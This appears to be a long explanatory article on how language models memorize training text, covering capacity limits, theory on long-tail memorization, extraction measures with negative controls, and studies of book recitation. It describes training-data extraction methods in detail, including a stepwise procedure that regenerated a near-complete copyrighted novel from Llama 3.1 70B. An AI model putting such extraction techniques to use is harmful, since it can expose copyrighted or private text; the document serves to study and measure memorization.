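If a model spread 252 billion bits evenly over 15 trillion tokens, a 50-token passage would get less than one bit, which is too little to reproduce it. So a model that recites long passages must have stored some texts in far more detail than others.

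### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiments with real web text, cut into 64-token sequences with all duplicates removed. They measured unintended memorization against an "oracle", the model with the best predictions on the evaluation text. As the dataset grew, memorization rose, then fell once the data exceeded the network's capacity. With very small datasets, the first 32 tokens of a training sequence were always enough to recover the rest. With the largest datasets, this worked about as often on training sequences as on unseen ones, so the remaining successes came from good prediction rather than memory.

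Part of the fall in memorization may come from how it is measured. A text counts only if the small network predicts it better than the oracle does, and the small network is generally worse at prediction. Its weights could hold a few bits specific to a text, and the measured memorization of that text could still be zero.

Morris and colleagues argue that a full network has to learn patterns that texts share because it can no longer store each text separately. But a network doesn't always need to be full before it generalizes. Song and Ye trained networks on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some of the smaller networks learned the general rule as soon as they fit the training examples, although they had enough capacity to memorize the answers. For these networks, learning the rule took less time than memorizing an equal amount of random data.

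A network that has reached its capacity also keeps some individual texts. One model with 20 million weights was trained past its capacity on mostly English text. The sequences it memorized most were those with the rarest words, and seventeen of the top twenty contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token.

### Repeated text pays for its storage

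The pretraining loss is summed over every token in the corpus and includes no penalty for the capacity used to store a text. Suppose a model stores the 250,000 bits that are specific to one book. This lowers the total loss by 250,000 bits if the book appears once in the corpus and by 25 million bits if it appears a hundred times, while using the same capacity.

The two-part code from the previous section does count the size of the weights, so storing a text that appears once doesn't shorten the total, because its bits only move from the residual code into the weights. Storing the text starts to save space when it appears a second time. A rule of grammar that takes the same space saves much more, since it helps encode billions of sentences. An ideal learner with limited capacity would therefore use it first for general rules, then for texts that recur often, and hardly at all for texts that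 appear once.

Actual training doesn't follow such a plan, but a text that appears repeatedly pushes the weights the same way each time, which leads to a similar result. Base models do recite duplicated text much more than other text. Duplication doesn't explain the Japanese sequence, because its dataset had no duplicates.

### Rare cases and the long tail

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the most accurate learner has to memorize some examples it has seen only once, including some that look like noise. The argument is about classification, such as deciding what animal a photograph shows.

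1. Each class is a mixture of many types. Photographs of birds differ by species, angle and setting, and some combinations are far rarer than others.
2. In a dataset of n examples, many types appear exactly once. If the other examples don't reveal the right label for such a type, the learner can only get it right by memorizing it.
3. Some of these types have a true frequency of around 1/n, so they are likely to come up again, and memorizing them improves accuracy. Others are so rare that memorizing them is pointless.
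4. A single example doesn't show how common its type is. To avoid missing the useful cases, the learner has to memorize the useless ones as well.

Feldman puts a price on failing to do this:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples that the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a type, given that exactly one of the n examples belongs to it. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, in which the frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common type is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their type. Each of these examples that the learner fails to fit lowers its accuracy by about 0.47/n, and a learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

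Feldman also points to experiments with differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the model. On photographs of house numbers, a model trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% without the restriction. The theory predicts this drop, but private training also adds noise and could reduce accuracy in other ways.

The argument depends on a long tail, meaning that types with a frequency near 1/n make up a sizeable share of the data, and on labels that the learner can't infer from other examples. It also assumes that getting one example right helps with others of its type. The argument covers only labels. In a language model the label is the next token, so Feldman's argument could explain why a model memorizes an obscure person's birthplace, but not why it would store a page of prose.

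### When a learner needs the whole example

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to whole examples, using a simplified version of next-token prediction. Each type has its own random string of d bits. A training example gives the name of a type, the beginning of its string up to a random point, and the next bit, with some bits flipped at random. At test time, the learner gets the name of a type and a new beginning, possibly of a different length, and must predict the next bit.

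Suppose the learner has seen only one example of that type. The test could be on any bit in the string, so the learner has to store every bit it saw, including the flipped ones, which it can't distinguish from the rest. Similarly, if other writers quote a poem, any line of it might appear in a future document, so a model that has seen the poem once can prepare for every line only by storing the whole poem.

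Brown and colleagues prove that this holds for any learning method. For a single type without noise, a learner whose error rate is within ε of the best possible must keep at least

(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε))

bits on average, where (d + 1)/2 is the average length of the example and h is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with the given probability. At ε = 0.01 the learner must keep about 86% of the example, and as ε approaches zero it must keep all of it. With as many equally common types as examples, about 37% of the examples are the only one of their type, so a large part of the dataset ends up in the model.

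The proof is about information and doesn't show that anyone could extract the data. But in a related task, Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on synthetic data and used only the classifiers' outputs to recover over 97% of the bits of the one-off examples.

Applying this to language models requires further assumptions. Brown and colleagues assume that the types are unrelated, which they call a significant simplification for natural language, where one text helps to predict another. The need to memorize also depends on scarce data. With enough examples of every type, the learner can average out the noise, and in some of their tasks a far smaller model then does as well as a larger one. Their theorem also applies only to learners close to the best possible accuracy, and nobody has shown that language models are that close. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization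 and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence from language models trained on artificial languages. When the models had learned a language best, they had already memorized nearly all of the training strings if the language had high entropy, and a sizeable share if it had low entropy. A simpler measure, which counted a string as memorized if the model's recall of it passed a fixed threshold, instead showed more memorization in the low-entropy language.

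### Does predictable text get memorized more?

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, tested whether base models memorize compressible text more easily. They gave open models 100 tokens from a training document and compared the next 50 tokens each model generated with the original. Their score is the number of single-token edits needed to turn one into the other, so zero means perfect recitation and a higher score means less memorization.

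For individual passages, the score correlated only moderately (about 0.6) with entropy, estimated from how often each token occurred. The researchers then pooled all passages with the same score and calculated the entropy of each pool. Across these pools, score and entropy rose together almost in a straight line, with correlations of 0.945 for OLMo 2 7B and 0.972 for the older OLMo 1B. The passages that OLMo 2 7B recited perfectly used only about a thousand different tokens in total.

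Pooling averages away the differences between passages, so the strong correlation can't be used to predict whether a model has memorized a particular passage. The correlation may not even be due to memorization. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.965 when they ran the same test on material published after OLMo 2's training. The model couldn't have memorized that material, so low entropy must partly reflect how easy a text is to continue, as with a table full of zeros.

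Experiments with random strings suggest the opposite. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports that models were better at guessing lower-entropy strings at first, but memorized them more slowly than higher-entropy strings. This fits Morris and colleagues' experiment, in which rare foreign-language sequences topped the list.

These results are compatible. A model needs to store few or no extra bits to reproduce a predictable passage. A line of Japanese in a mostly English corpus takes many more, and memorizing it reduces the loss more.

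## How can stored text be told apart from good prediction?

A model may continue a passage in its original words because it has stored them, or because any good predictor would choose the same words. Researchers separate these explanations by testing passages too long to match by chance and running the same tests on text the model has never seen. They use four main measures, which differ in how the model is prompted and how closely its output has to match the original.

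### Continuing a known passage

The prefix test, which researchers call discoverable extraction, usually uses a 100-token passage from the training data. The model gets the first 50 tokens and has to produce the other 50 exactly. At each step it outputs the most probable token, a procedure called greedy decoding, so it gives the same answer every time.

The test takes little compute, and developers often report its results when they release a model. But the result is only pass or fail. A model fails if it gives a different word a slightly higher probability at just one position, even if it would often produce the original passage when sampling tokens according to their probabilities. The tester also needs to have the passage already, so a success doesn't show that someone without it could extract it from the model.

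### Searching the model's output

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, measured how much training data someone without access to it could extract. They prompted open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, let them generate text, and searched the output for any run of 50 tokens that also appeared in the training data.

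Searching terabytes of text for each sequence would take far too long without an index, so the researchers used a suffix array, which lists every position in the data in the sorted order of the text that starts there. A program can then find any string by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. Earlier researchers had checked outputs by hand with Google and confirmed only about 600 memorized sequences in GPT-2. The indexed search found hundreds of thousands or millions in each open model.

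To set the minimum length, Nasr and colleagues measured accidental overlap in news articles newer than RedPajama, the largest of the training datasets. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap ran longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure to 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, to be safe. Fifty tokens has become the usual minimum for a claim of extraction. The researchers also discarded low-entropy output, such as lists of numbers.

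This method finds only text that the model produces and the index contains. ChatGPT's training data is secret, so Nasr and colleagues built an index from nine terabytes of public web text. The amount of memorized text found also depends on how much output the researchers generate. Pythia 1.4B at first seemed to have memorized more than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but the order reversed as both models produced more text.

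### The probability of the original words

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes or no of the prefix test with a probability. If z₁ to z₁₀₀ are the tokens of the passage, the probability that the model continues the first 50 with exactly the other 50 is

p = P(z₅₁ | z₁ … z₅₀) × P(z₅₂ | z₁ … z₅₁) × … × P(z₁₀₀ | z₁ … z₉₉).

To compute this, a program runs the whole passage through the model once and reads off the probability the model assigned to each original token, without generating any text.

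If the model gives each token of a 50-token continuation a probability of 90%, the probability p of generating the whole continuation is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the original appears about once in 200 attempts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%. This requires a geometric mean probability of at least 0.001^(1/50), or about 87%, per token. The equivalent code length is at most about ten bits for the whole continuation, or 0.2 bits per token. Three tokens at 10% each lower p to 0.1% even if the model gives the other 47 a probability of 100%.

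The result depends on how the model picks its tokens. Cooper and colleagues let it choose only among the 40 most probable tokens at each step, a common setting called top-k sampling. If any token in the original text ranks 41st or lower, p is exactly zero.

To measure a whole book, they repeat the calculation for a 100-token window starting every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. The book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation. High coverage means that the model can produce the book in pieces, given the right 50 tokens before each piece, but not necessarily in one go.

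### Near-verbatim matches

A continuation fails an exact-match test if it adds a space after a dash, although a reader would hardly notice the difference. Near-verbatim tests therefore allow a few edits, each inserting, deleting or replacing one token. If a test allows five edits, the near-verbatim probability is the total probability of all continuations within five edits of the original.

There are far too many of these to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even two replacements in a 50-token passage can produce more than a trillion variants. Sampling is slow as well, since a reliable estimate near the 0.1% threshold takes about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a shortcut:

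1. The program extends the prompt by each of the model's 40 most probable next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results.
2. It extends each of those 20 by 40 more tokens and again keeps the 20 most probable of the 800 candidates. It repeats this until one token is left to add.
3. At the last step it keeps all 800 candidates and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original.

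The total is a lower bound, because each candidate is a possible output with an exactly known probability and the search may have missed others. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. It works because almost every token in a memorized passage, or in a slight variant of it, ranks near the top of the model's predictions.

Llama 1 13B's greedy continuation of one passage from *The Great Gatsby* differed slightly from the original, so the model failed the exact prefix test. The exact text had a probability of 14%, and the total probability of near-verbatim continuations was at least 72%. The table shows how the results depend on the measure for the base model OLMo 2 32B, tested on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data.

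| What counts as extracted | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Matching continuations have a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

All four figures describe the same weights, so the strictest test missed about three quarters of what the most sensitive one found. The extra matches are unlikely to be accidents, because the rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 newer Wikipedia passages. Some memorized passages cannot pass an exact test. In Llama 2 70B, 1,606 windows of *The Great Gatsby* reached the threshold only when near matches counted, and for four fifths of these the exact text had a probability of zero. The differences were mostly in spelling, punctuation and minor syntax, perhaps because the model had trained on several editions. A test that allows five edits still misses paraphrases and translations.

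### Text the model has never seen

A negative control applies the same test to text that the model can't have memorized, so any success is a false positive. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which the prompt contains the answer. They asked a chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages they supplied. It repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data exactly, and 70.6% of passages it had never seen. Without the second figure, the first might look like evidence of memorization.

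A prompt can also give away text less obviously, by summarising a scene in such detail that a capable model may reassemble the names and phrases into the original wording. In an example Cooper invented, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam, and their decision to go down to the marsh. A model could then write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having been trained on the book. This is one of Cooper's objections to a score that counts matches of only five words.

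Controls also show why the length of the output matters. Cooper and colleagues gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and, as controls, 5,000 from entries dated after its training. The model produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the controls, so good prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. It produced the next 50 tokens for 37 training passages and one control, which turned out to contain text the model had trained on.

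Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study of books used controls to check its 0.1% threshold. In one control, they tested books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 25 to 800 tokens. Longer prompts extracted more text, but the gains levelled off, and parts of most books never reached the threshold. So a long prompt isn't enough to make every passage look memorized.

They then tested Microsoft's Phi 4 on one of the same books, Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 had not been trained on whole copyrighted books. Only four small areas of the book reached the threshold. These were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably seen elsewhere.

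Finally, they tested Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. In one, a novel with about 62,000 windows, only the copyright notice and popular quotations passed the 0.1% threshold. No other window reached even a trillionth of it. The threshold is therefore very cautious, and results based on it almost certainly undercount memorization.

Researchers can also use the control scores to set a less cautious threshold. In their later work on Wikipedia, Cooper and colleagues accepted a false-positive rate of one in a thousand. With 5,000 controls, they set the threshold at the fifth-highest control score and counted only passages that scored above it. The threshold was a probability of about 0.0009% for 50-token continuations but 95% for ten-token ones, because short text is so often predictable that only a near-certain continuation is evidence of storage.

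The false-positive rate is only as reliable as the controls. If the controls are harder to predict than the tested passages, the threshold will be too low. If they contain text from the training data, the threshold will usually be too high, which hides memorization but doesn't create false positives. For a single book, the closest match is often a later book by the same author. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* served as the control for *The Hunger Games* after the researchers removed its quotations from Poe's "The Raven". No such control exists for Sherlock Holmes, because Arthur Conan Doyle died in 1930.

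### Can the right prompt produce anything?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues make an objection similar to Cowen's toothpick. They argue that an output alone doesn't prove memorization, citing work by Geiping and colleagues that shows people can coerce a model into outputting almost any string.

Telling stored text apart from good prediction is a serious problem for tests that search for a prompt. One such test counts a text as memorized if the search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. It succeeded on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing every shot you don't take, and also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's remark was one token shorter than the remark and contained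 several of its words.

The objection is much weaker against the prefix test, because the prompt is whatever text precedes the passage in the source, so the tester can't tune it. Morris and colleagues reply that even a natural prefix can't separate memory from skill, since a model can complete a sum it has never seen. That is true of a single success, but the model would complete a control group of unseen sums just as often, so the comparison would give no reason to claim memorization.

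### Completing text that was not in the training data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) raise another objection in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half the model could produce from the first. They then deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences.

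Most of that 40% seems to come from near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for close variants of a few randomly chosen sequences from that group and found some for every one. When they instead removed any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the new models completed only about 1% of the targets, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment with OLMo 2 1B, and many of the sequences that model had memorized were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different copies. The main experiments by Liu and colleagues also tested completions of only 25 tokens, half the usual minimum.

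An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that "trained on" is hard to define. They fine-tuned small models on corrupted copies of a new text, with about half the tokens replaced by random ones. Even a model with half a billion weights learned to complete the text word for word, although no copy contained it intact. Cooper and colleagues propose counting a passage as training data if the corpus contains anything within a small number of edits of it. This definition covers near-duplicates, but it wouldn't cover the corrupted copies because they are too many edits away from the original text.

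The source of a passage matters when deciding whether a developer trained on a particular book, but not when deciding whether the weights store the passage. For example, Phi 4 could recite Bible verses that Coates quotes, but this was no evidence that it had been trained on Coates.

### Predictable text and missed text

Unlike near-duplicates, the templates and number runs described in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* can be false positives. Entropy filters remove the most obvious ones, and matched controls show how common the rest are. But because controls give only a rate for a group, they might show that a quarter of the ten-token successes could be good prediction without identifying which ones. For a single predictable passage, the number of bits that training saved is a better guide.

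All four measures can also miss stored text. In the 2025 study, parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B even with 800-token prompts. The model may still have stored those parts, so the measures give only lower bounds on how much it has memorized. This is a particular problem for chatbots, because the prefix test was made for base models. A chatbot may reply to the prompt instead of continuing it, and so fail the test even if it has stored the passage.

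## How much of its training text can a base model reproduce?

A typical base model can reproduce about 1% of its training text exactly, a few dozen words at a time, when given the words just before each passage. The share varies greatly between texts. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but less than 2% of most books researchers have tested on it.

### From 600 sequences to millions

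Early measurements differed by a factor of about 100,000. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 with short strings from the internet and obtained the 600 or so sequences mentioned earlier. These amount to roughly 0.00001% of the model's training data, a figure the researchers regarded as a loose lower bound because checking by hand took so long. Carlini and another group of colleagues used prefix tests in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023). This and similar studies found that many models could complete about 1% of their training text from some 50 tokens of context.

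Nasr and colleagues tested two explanations for the gap. Prompts taken from the training data might draw out far more text than an outsider's prompts, or the outsider's prompts might have worked all along but nobody had been able to check the output against the training data. They repeated the 2021 attack on nine open models whose training data they could search, generated a billion tokens from each, and found that the second explanation was mostly right.

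Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the tokens these models generated belonged to memorized sequences. Each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different 50-token strings from its training data. The number of separate passages is much smaller, because these strings can overlap. For example, a reproduced software licence of 1,000 tokens contains 951 of them.

Even these counts were too low. GPT-Neo 6B produced about 590,000 different memorized strings in its first billion tokens, and over 30 million when the researchers generated 500 times as much text. Such a total is hard to predict from a small sample. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. This method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model outputs some memorized strings far more often than others. Nasr and colleagues used a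 better estimator, but their lower bound for GPT-Neo 6B was still only 3.6 million.

### Size, copies and prompt length

The 2023 study found more memorization when the model was larger, when the text was repeated in the training data, and when the prompt was longer. Later experiments on other models mostly had similar results.

Larger models can reproduce much more of their training text. In their work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues counted the passages of *The Great Gatsby* that three sizes of Llama 2 could reproduce with at most five edits. They found 240 passages with 7 billion weights, 535 with 13 billion and 4,324 with 70 billion, so ten times as many weights gave 18 times as many passages. The largest model also spread its probability over more variants of the text. For a typical passage that only the 70B model could reproduce, the exact original accounted for about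 13% of that probability and slightly altered copies for the rest. Tests that count only exact matches therefore miss more in larger models, at least for this book.

Removing duplicates from a corpus doesn't always reduce memorization, although repetition clearly increases it. Nasr and colleagues tested two versions of Pythia 6.9B. The version trained on deduplicated data produced 1.31 million different memorized strings, and the ordinary version produced 1.28 million. The deduplicated corpus may still have contained passages that recur in otherwise different documents, or the model may have made more passes over the smaller corpus.

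In its review of earlier research, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, within a group of similar languages, models tend to memorize more from those with less training data.

Longer prompts can greatly increase how much of a book a model can reproduce. In Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study of books, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The study also shows that the amount depends heavily on the text.

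### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight base models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated through file-sharing. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3. The researchers drew 100 of the books at random and picked the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers, obscure academic titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

The table gives each book's coverage in per cent, using 50-token prompts and the 0.1% threshold.

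| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3 | 34.8 | 58.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| *On Liberty* | 90.8 | 73.1 | 80.5 | 23.1 | 7.9 |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 88.8 | 73.6 | 26.9 | 12.5 | 8.7 |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 84.2 | 72.6 | 27.3 | 56.9 | 5.6 |
| *1984* | 81.2 | 67.3 | 30.6 | 16.2 | 5.1 |
| *Ulysses* | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
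| *The Alchemist* | 49.1 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 14.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Memorized books are overrepresented among these titles. By this measure, most of the models memorized little or nothing of most of the 200 books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, had coverage below 2% for most of the books, although its coverage exceeded 50% for at least fifteen.

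Coverage of less than 1% usually isn't evidence that a model learned from the book itself. Phi 4, which had no whole copyrighted books in its training data, scored 0.3% on *Sandman Slim*, and Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.4%. Copyright notices and popular quotations are enough to produce such scores.

The high figures depend partly on the threshold. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage falls from 96% to 91% if each continuation must have a probability of at least 1%, to 75% at a threshold of 10%, and to 43% at 50%. So for 43% of the book, someone who prompted the model with the right 50 tokens would get the next 50 verbatim at least half the time.

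### Why some books and not others

Model size explains only part of the variation. Coverage of *Ulysses* is 76.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 1.6% for Llama 1 65B and 0.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size. Whether the book was in the training data doesn't explain the difference between the two Llama models either, because Meta used Books3 for both.

Newer Llama models usually memorize more than older ones of similar size. Meta added books from LibGen, another pirate library, when it trained Llama 3, so the newer models may have seen more copies of the same titles, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. The trend also has exceptions, such as *On Liberty*, where coverage fell from 73% in Llama 1 65B to 50% in Llama 2 70B before rising to 90% in Llama 3 70B.

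Many of the books with high coverage are famous, but some bestsellers have low coverage. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage is 2.7% for *Fifty Shades of Grey*, one of the best-selling novels of its decade, and 1.2% for *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* sells far fewer copies today, but it is out of copyright, so any website can post it. The number of copies and quotations in the training data probably matters more than sales. That would also explain why the seven largest models all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, since both contain famous lines that many websites quote.

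This explanation is plausible but untested for these books, because Meta hasn't released Llama 3's training data and outsiders can't count the copies. Copyright status alone is a poor guide to how much of a book a model memorizes, since Llama 3.1 70B memorized most of several *Harry Potter* books and 69% of *The Hobbit*, all of which are still in copyright. The author isn't a reliable guide either. The model's coverage of three books by Ta-Nehisi Coates was 14.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.9% for *The Water Dancer* and zero for *The Beautiful Struggle*.

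### A whole book from its first few words

Coverage only shows that a model can produce a book in pieces, so Cooper and colleagues also tried to generate *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B in one go, supplying only its opening.

1. They prompted the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the beginning of the first sentence.
2. The model generated 50 tokens using beam search, which here kept track of the eight most probable continuations.
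3. The program added those tokens to the prompt and repeated the process. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest 50 each time.

After the first few pages, the prompt contained none of the text the researchers had supplied. Their only other help was with chapter breaks, where the model tended to stop, so the program inserted the next heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE", which gives no clue to the chapter's wording.

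The result was the near-complete copy with a 99.2% match described earlier. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitalization and the marking of italics. Very occasionally the model skipped a one-line paragraph, but it then continued correctly.

The researchers found settings that worked after only a handful of attempts. But they call the book an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the others they tested, and the experiment doesn't show how many novels a short prompt could retrieve this way.

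### Stored passages that are out of reach

Llama 3.1 70B has memorized much more of some books than anyone could get it to output. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues replaced the fixed 0.1% threshold with a separate one for each book, set by its control, a later book by the same author. This raised the estimates considerably:

| Book | Coverage at the 0.1% threshold | Coverage at the book's own threshold |
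|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10.1% | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 14.2% | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 14.3% | 31.3% |

A fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, was also in the training data, but only one of its passages met the threshold, so the lower thresholds don't make every book look memorized.

The estimates come mainly from passages well above the probability threshold. Raising the threshold by a factor of 100,000 lowers the figure for *The Da Vinci Code* from 68.5% to 55.6%. But the method doesn't give a false-positive rate for individual books.

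Much of this text is impractical to extract. With 100,000 attempts at each passage, a user could expect exact copies covering 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, or 18.7% allowing up to five edits per passage. Over half the book therefore stands out from unseen text enough to count as memorized, but ordinary sampling is unlikely to reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that both stands out from unseen text and appears within a realistic number of attempts.

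The same approach also gives a higher estimate for more ordinary text. The 37 Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B continued exactly were 0.74% of those tested. Using probabilities and a threshold set from unseen articles, Cooper and colleagues estimated that 2.64% were memorized, after subtracting expected false positives.

### How a low average can hide a whole book

In the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues also measured the average rate across Books3. They drew 4,000 books at random and tested ten 100-token passages from each, and did this three times with different books. The highest average among the 13 models was only about 0.6%, for Llama 3.1 70B, even though that model had memorized more than half the text of each of at least fifteen of the 200 books.

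The 0.6% average seems to come mostly from a few books rather than from a little of every book. The results for individual books look roughly as if the model had memorized six books in every thousand from cover to cover, and only scattered copyright notices and quotations from the others.

A random sample is also a poor way to find such books. A sample of 4,000 books from nearly 200,000 has about a 2% chance of including any particular title. If *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were included and the model completed all ten passages, the average would rise by only 0.025 percentage points. A developer could therefore report a low, accurate average for a model that can recite a famous novel.

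An average rate counts separate passages, each with one starting point, while coverage counts characters. A character counts as covered if the model reproduces any one of the roughly twenty overlapping continuations that contain it. Nasr and colleagues' figures of 0.16% to 1.44% are the share of a model's output that comes from memory, so they can't show what share of the training data the model has memorized. Lemley and Cooper cite estimates of between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, each an average for a particular model, dataset and test.

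### Recitation without an attack

Most of these tests use prompts from the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares such prompts with inputs not designed to extract training data, using three base models whose training data is public. Comma has 7 billion weights and was trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further pretraining, mostly on Danish. OLMo 3 32B, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, mainly from the web.

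The researchers collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each kind of input and searched the full training corpus for matches to each output. They removed ordinary sentences that occurred in the corpus from the inputs so that none could accidentally act as a prefix test. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. DFM Decoder has two columns because the researchers searched its English and Danish data separately.

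| Input | Comma | DFM Decoder, English data | DFM Decoder, Danish data | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sentence resembling the training data | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 13.6 | 11.4 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| One common word | 10.9 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 8.6 |
| No text at all | 17.7 | 1.9 | 11.0 | 41.4 |

The models rarely recited training text when prompted with ordinary sentences, even sentences that resembled the training data. With no prompt, however, OLMo 3 recited training text in 41% of its outputs, far more often than when it was given the opening of a real training document. The one very low figure in that row is DFM Decoder's. Without a prompt, it mostly wrote Danish, so few of its outputs could match the English data.

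Most of what the models recited without a prompt was boilerplate. Barmina and colleagues examined 100 outputs that matched training text for each model and input, favouring the longest matches. For OLMo 3 without a prompt, 72 of the 100 were code or coding exercises. For Comma, about half were software licences and code. DFM Decoder's Danish matches were mostly formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers, such as auctions and property sales. When used as prompts, everyday sentences sometimes led to Bible passages, and a sentence from an academic paper could lead to an open-access licence.

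The corpus usually contained several copies of the recited text. In OLMo 3's data, the first 50 tokens of a typical long match occurred between 18 and 71 times, depending on the input. But duplication doesn't explain every match. Without a prompt, 6.6% of Comma's outputs contained a long match whose opening occurred only once in its corpus. The figure was 5.1% when the prompt was the start of a training document, and 0.4% for OLMo 3 without a prompt. The search counted only exact copies, so some of these passages may have had near-duplicates.

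Of the outputs prompted by training prefixes, between 9.0% and 13.6% contained a long match, but only 1.0% to 2.2% continued the prompted document with its actual next 50 tokens. Most of the reproduced text came from other documents. A standard prefix test would have counted outputs that matched only other documents as failures, giving a rate close to the usual 1%.

None of these results show how often models reproduce training text in everyday use. The inputs were not real users' requests, and Barmina and colleagues didn't test prompts that name a book or its author. They also tested only two families of base models. Larger or newer models could reproduce more or less, given how much Llama's memorization changed between versions.

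### More pretraining on different text

Comparing Comma with DFM Decoder shows what happens to memorized text when pretraining continues on a different mixture. Comma was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and DFM Decoder is the same model trained on another 30 billion, two thirds of them Danish and one third from the original English corpus.

The extra training reduced recitation of the English corpus only modestly. With the same training prefixes, the share of outputs containing a long match fell from 13.6% to 11.4%, and the share that correctly continued the prompted document fell from 2.2% to 1.9%. The drop was larger when the model was prompted with only one English word, from 10.9% to 6.5%.

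The extra training was short, at 1.5% of the original amount, and it repeatedly re-exposed the model to the English corpus. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the English text the model could still reproduce after training on 30 billion tokens of Danish alone.

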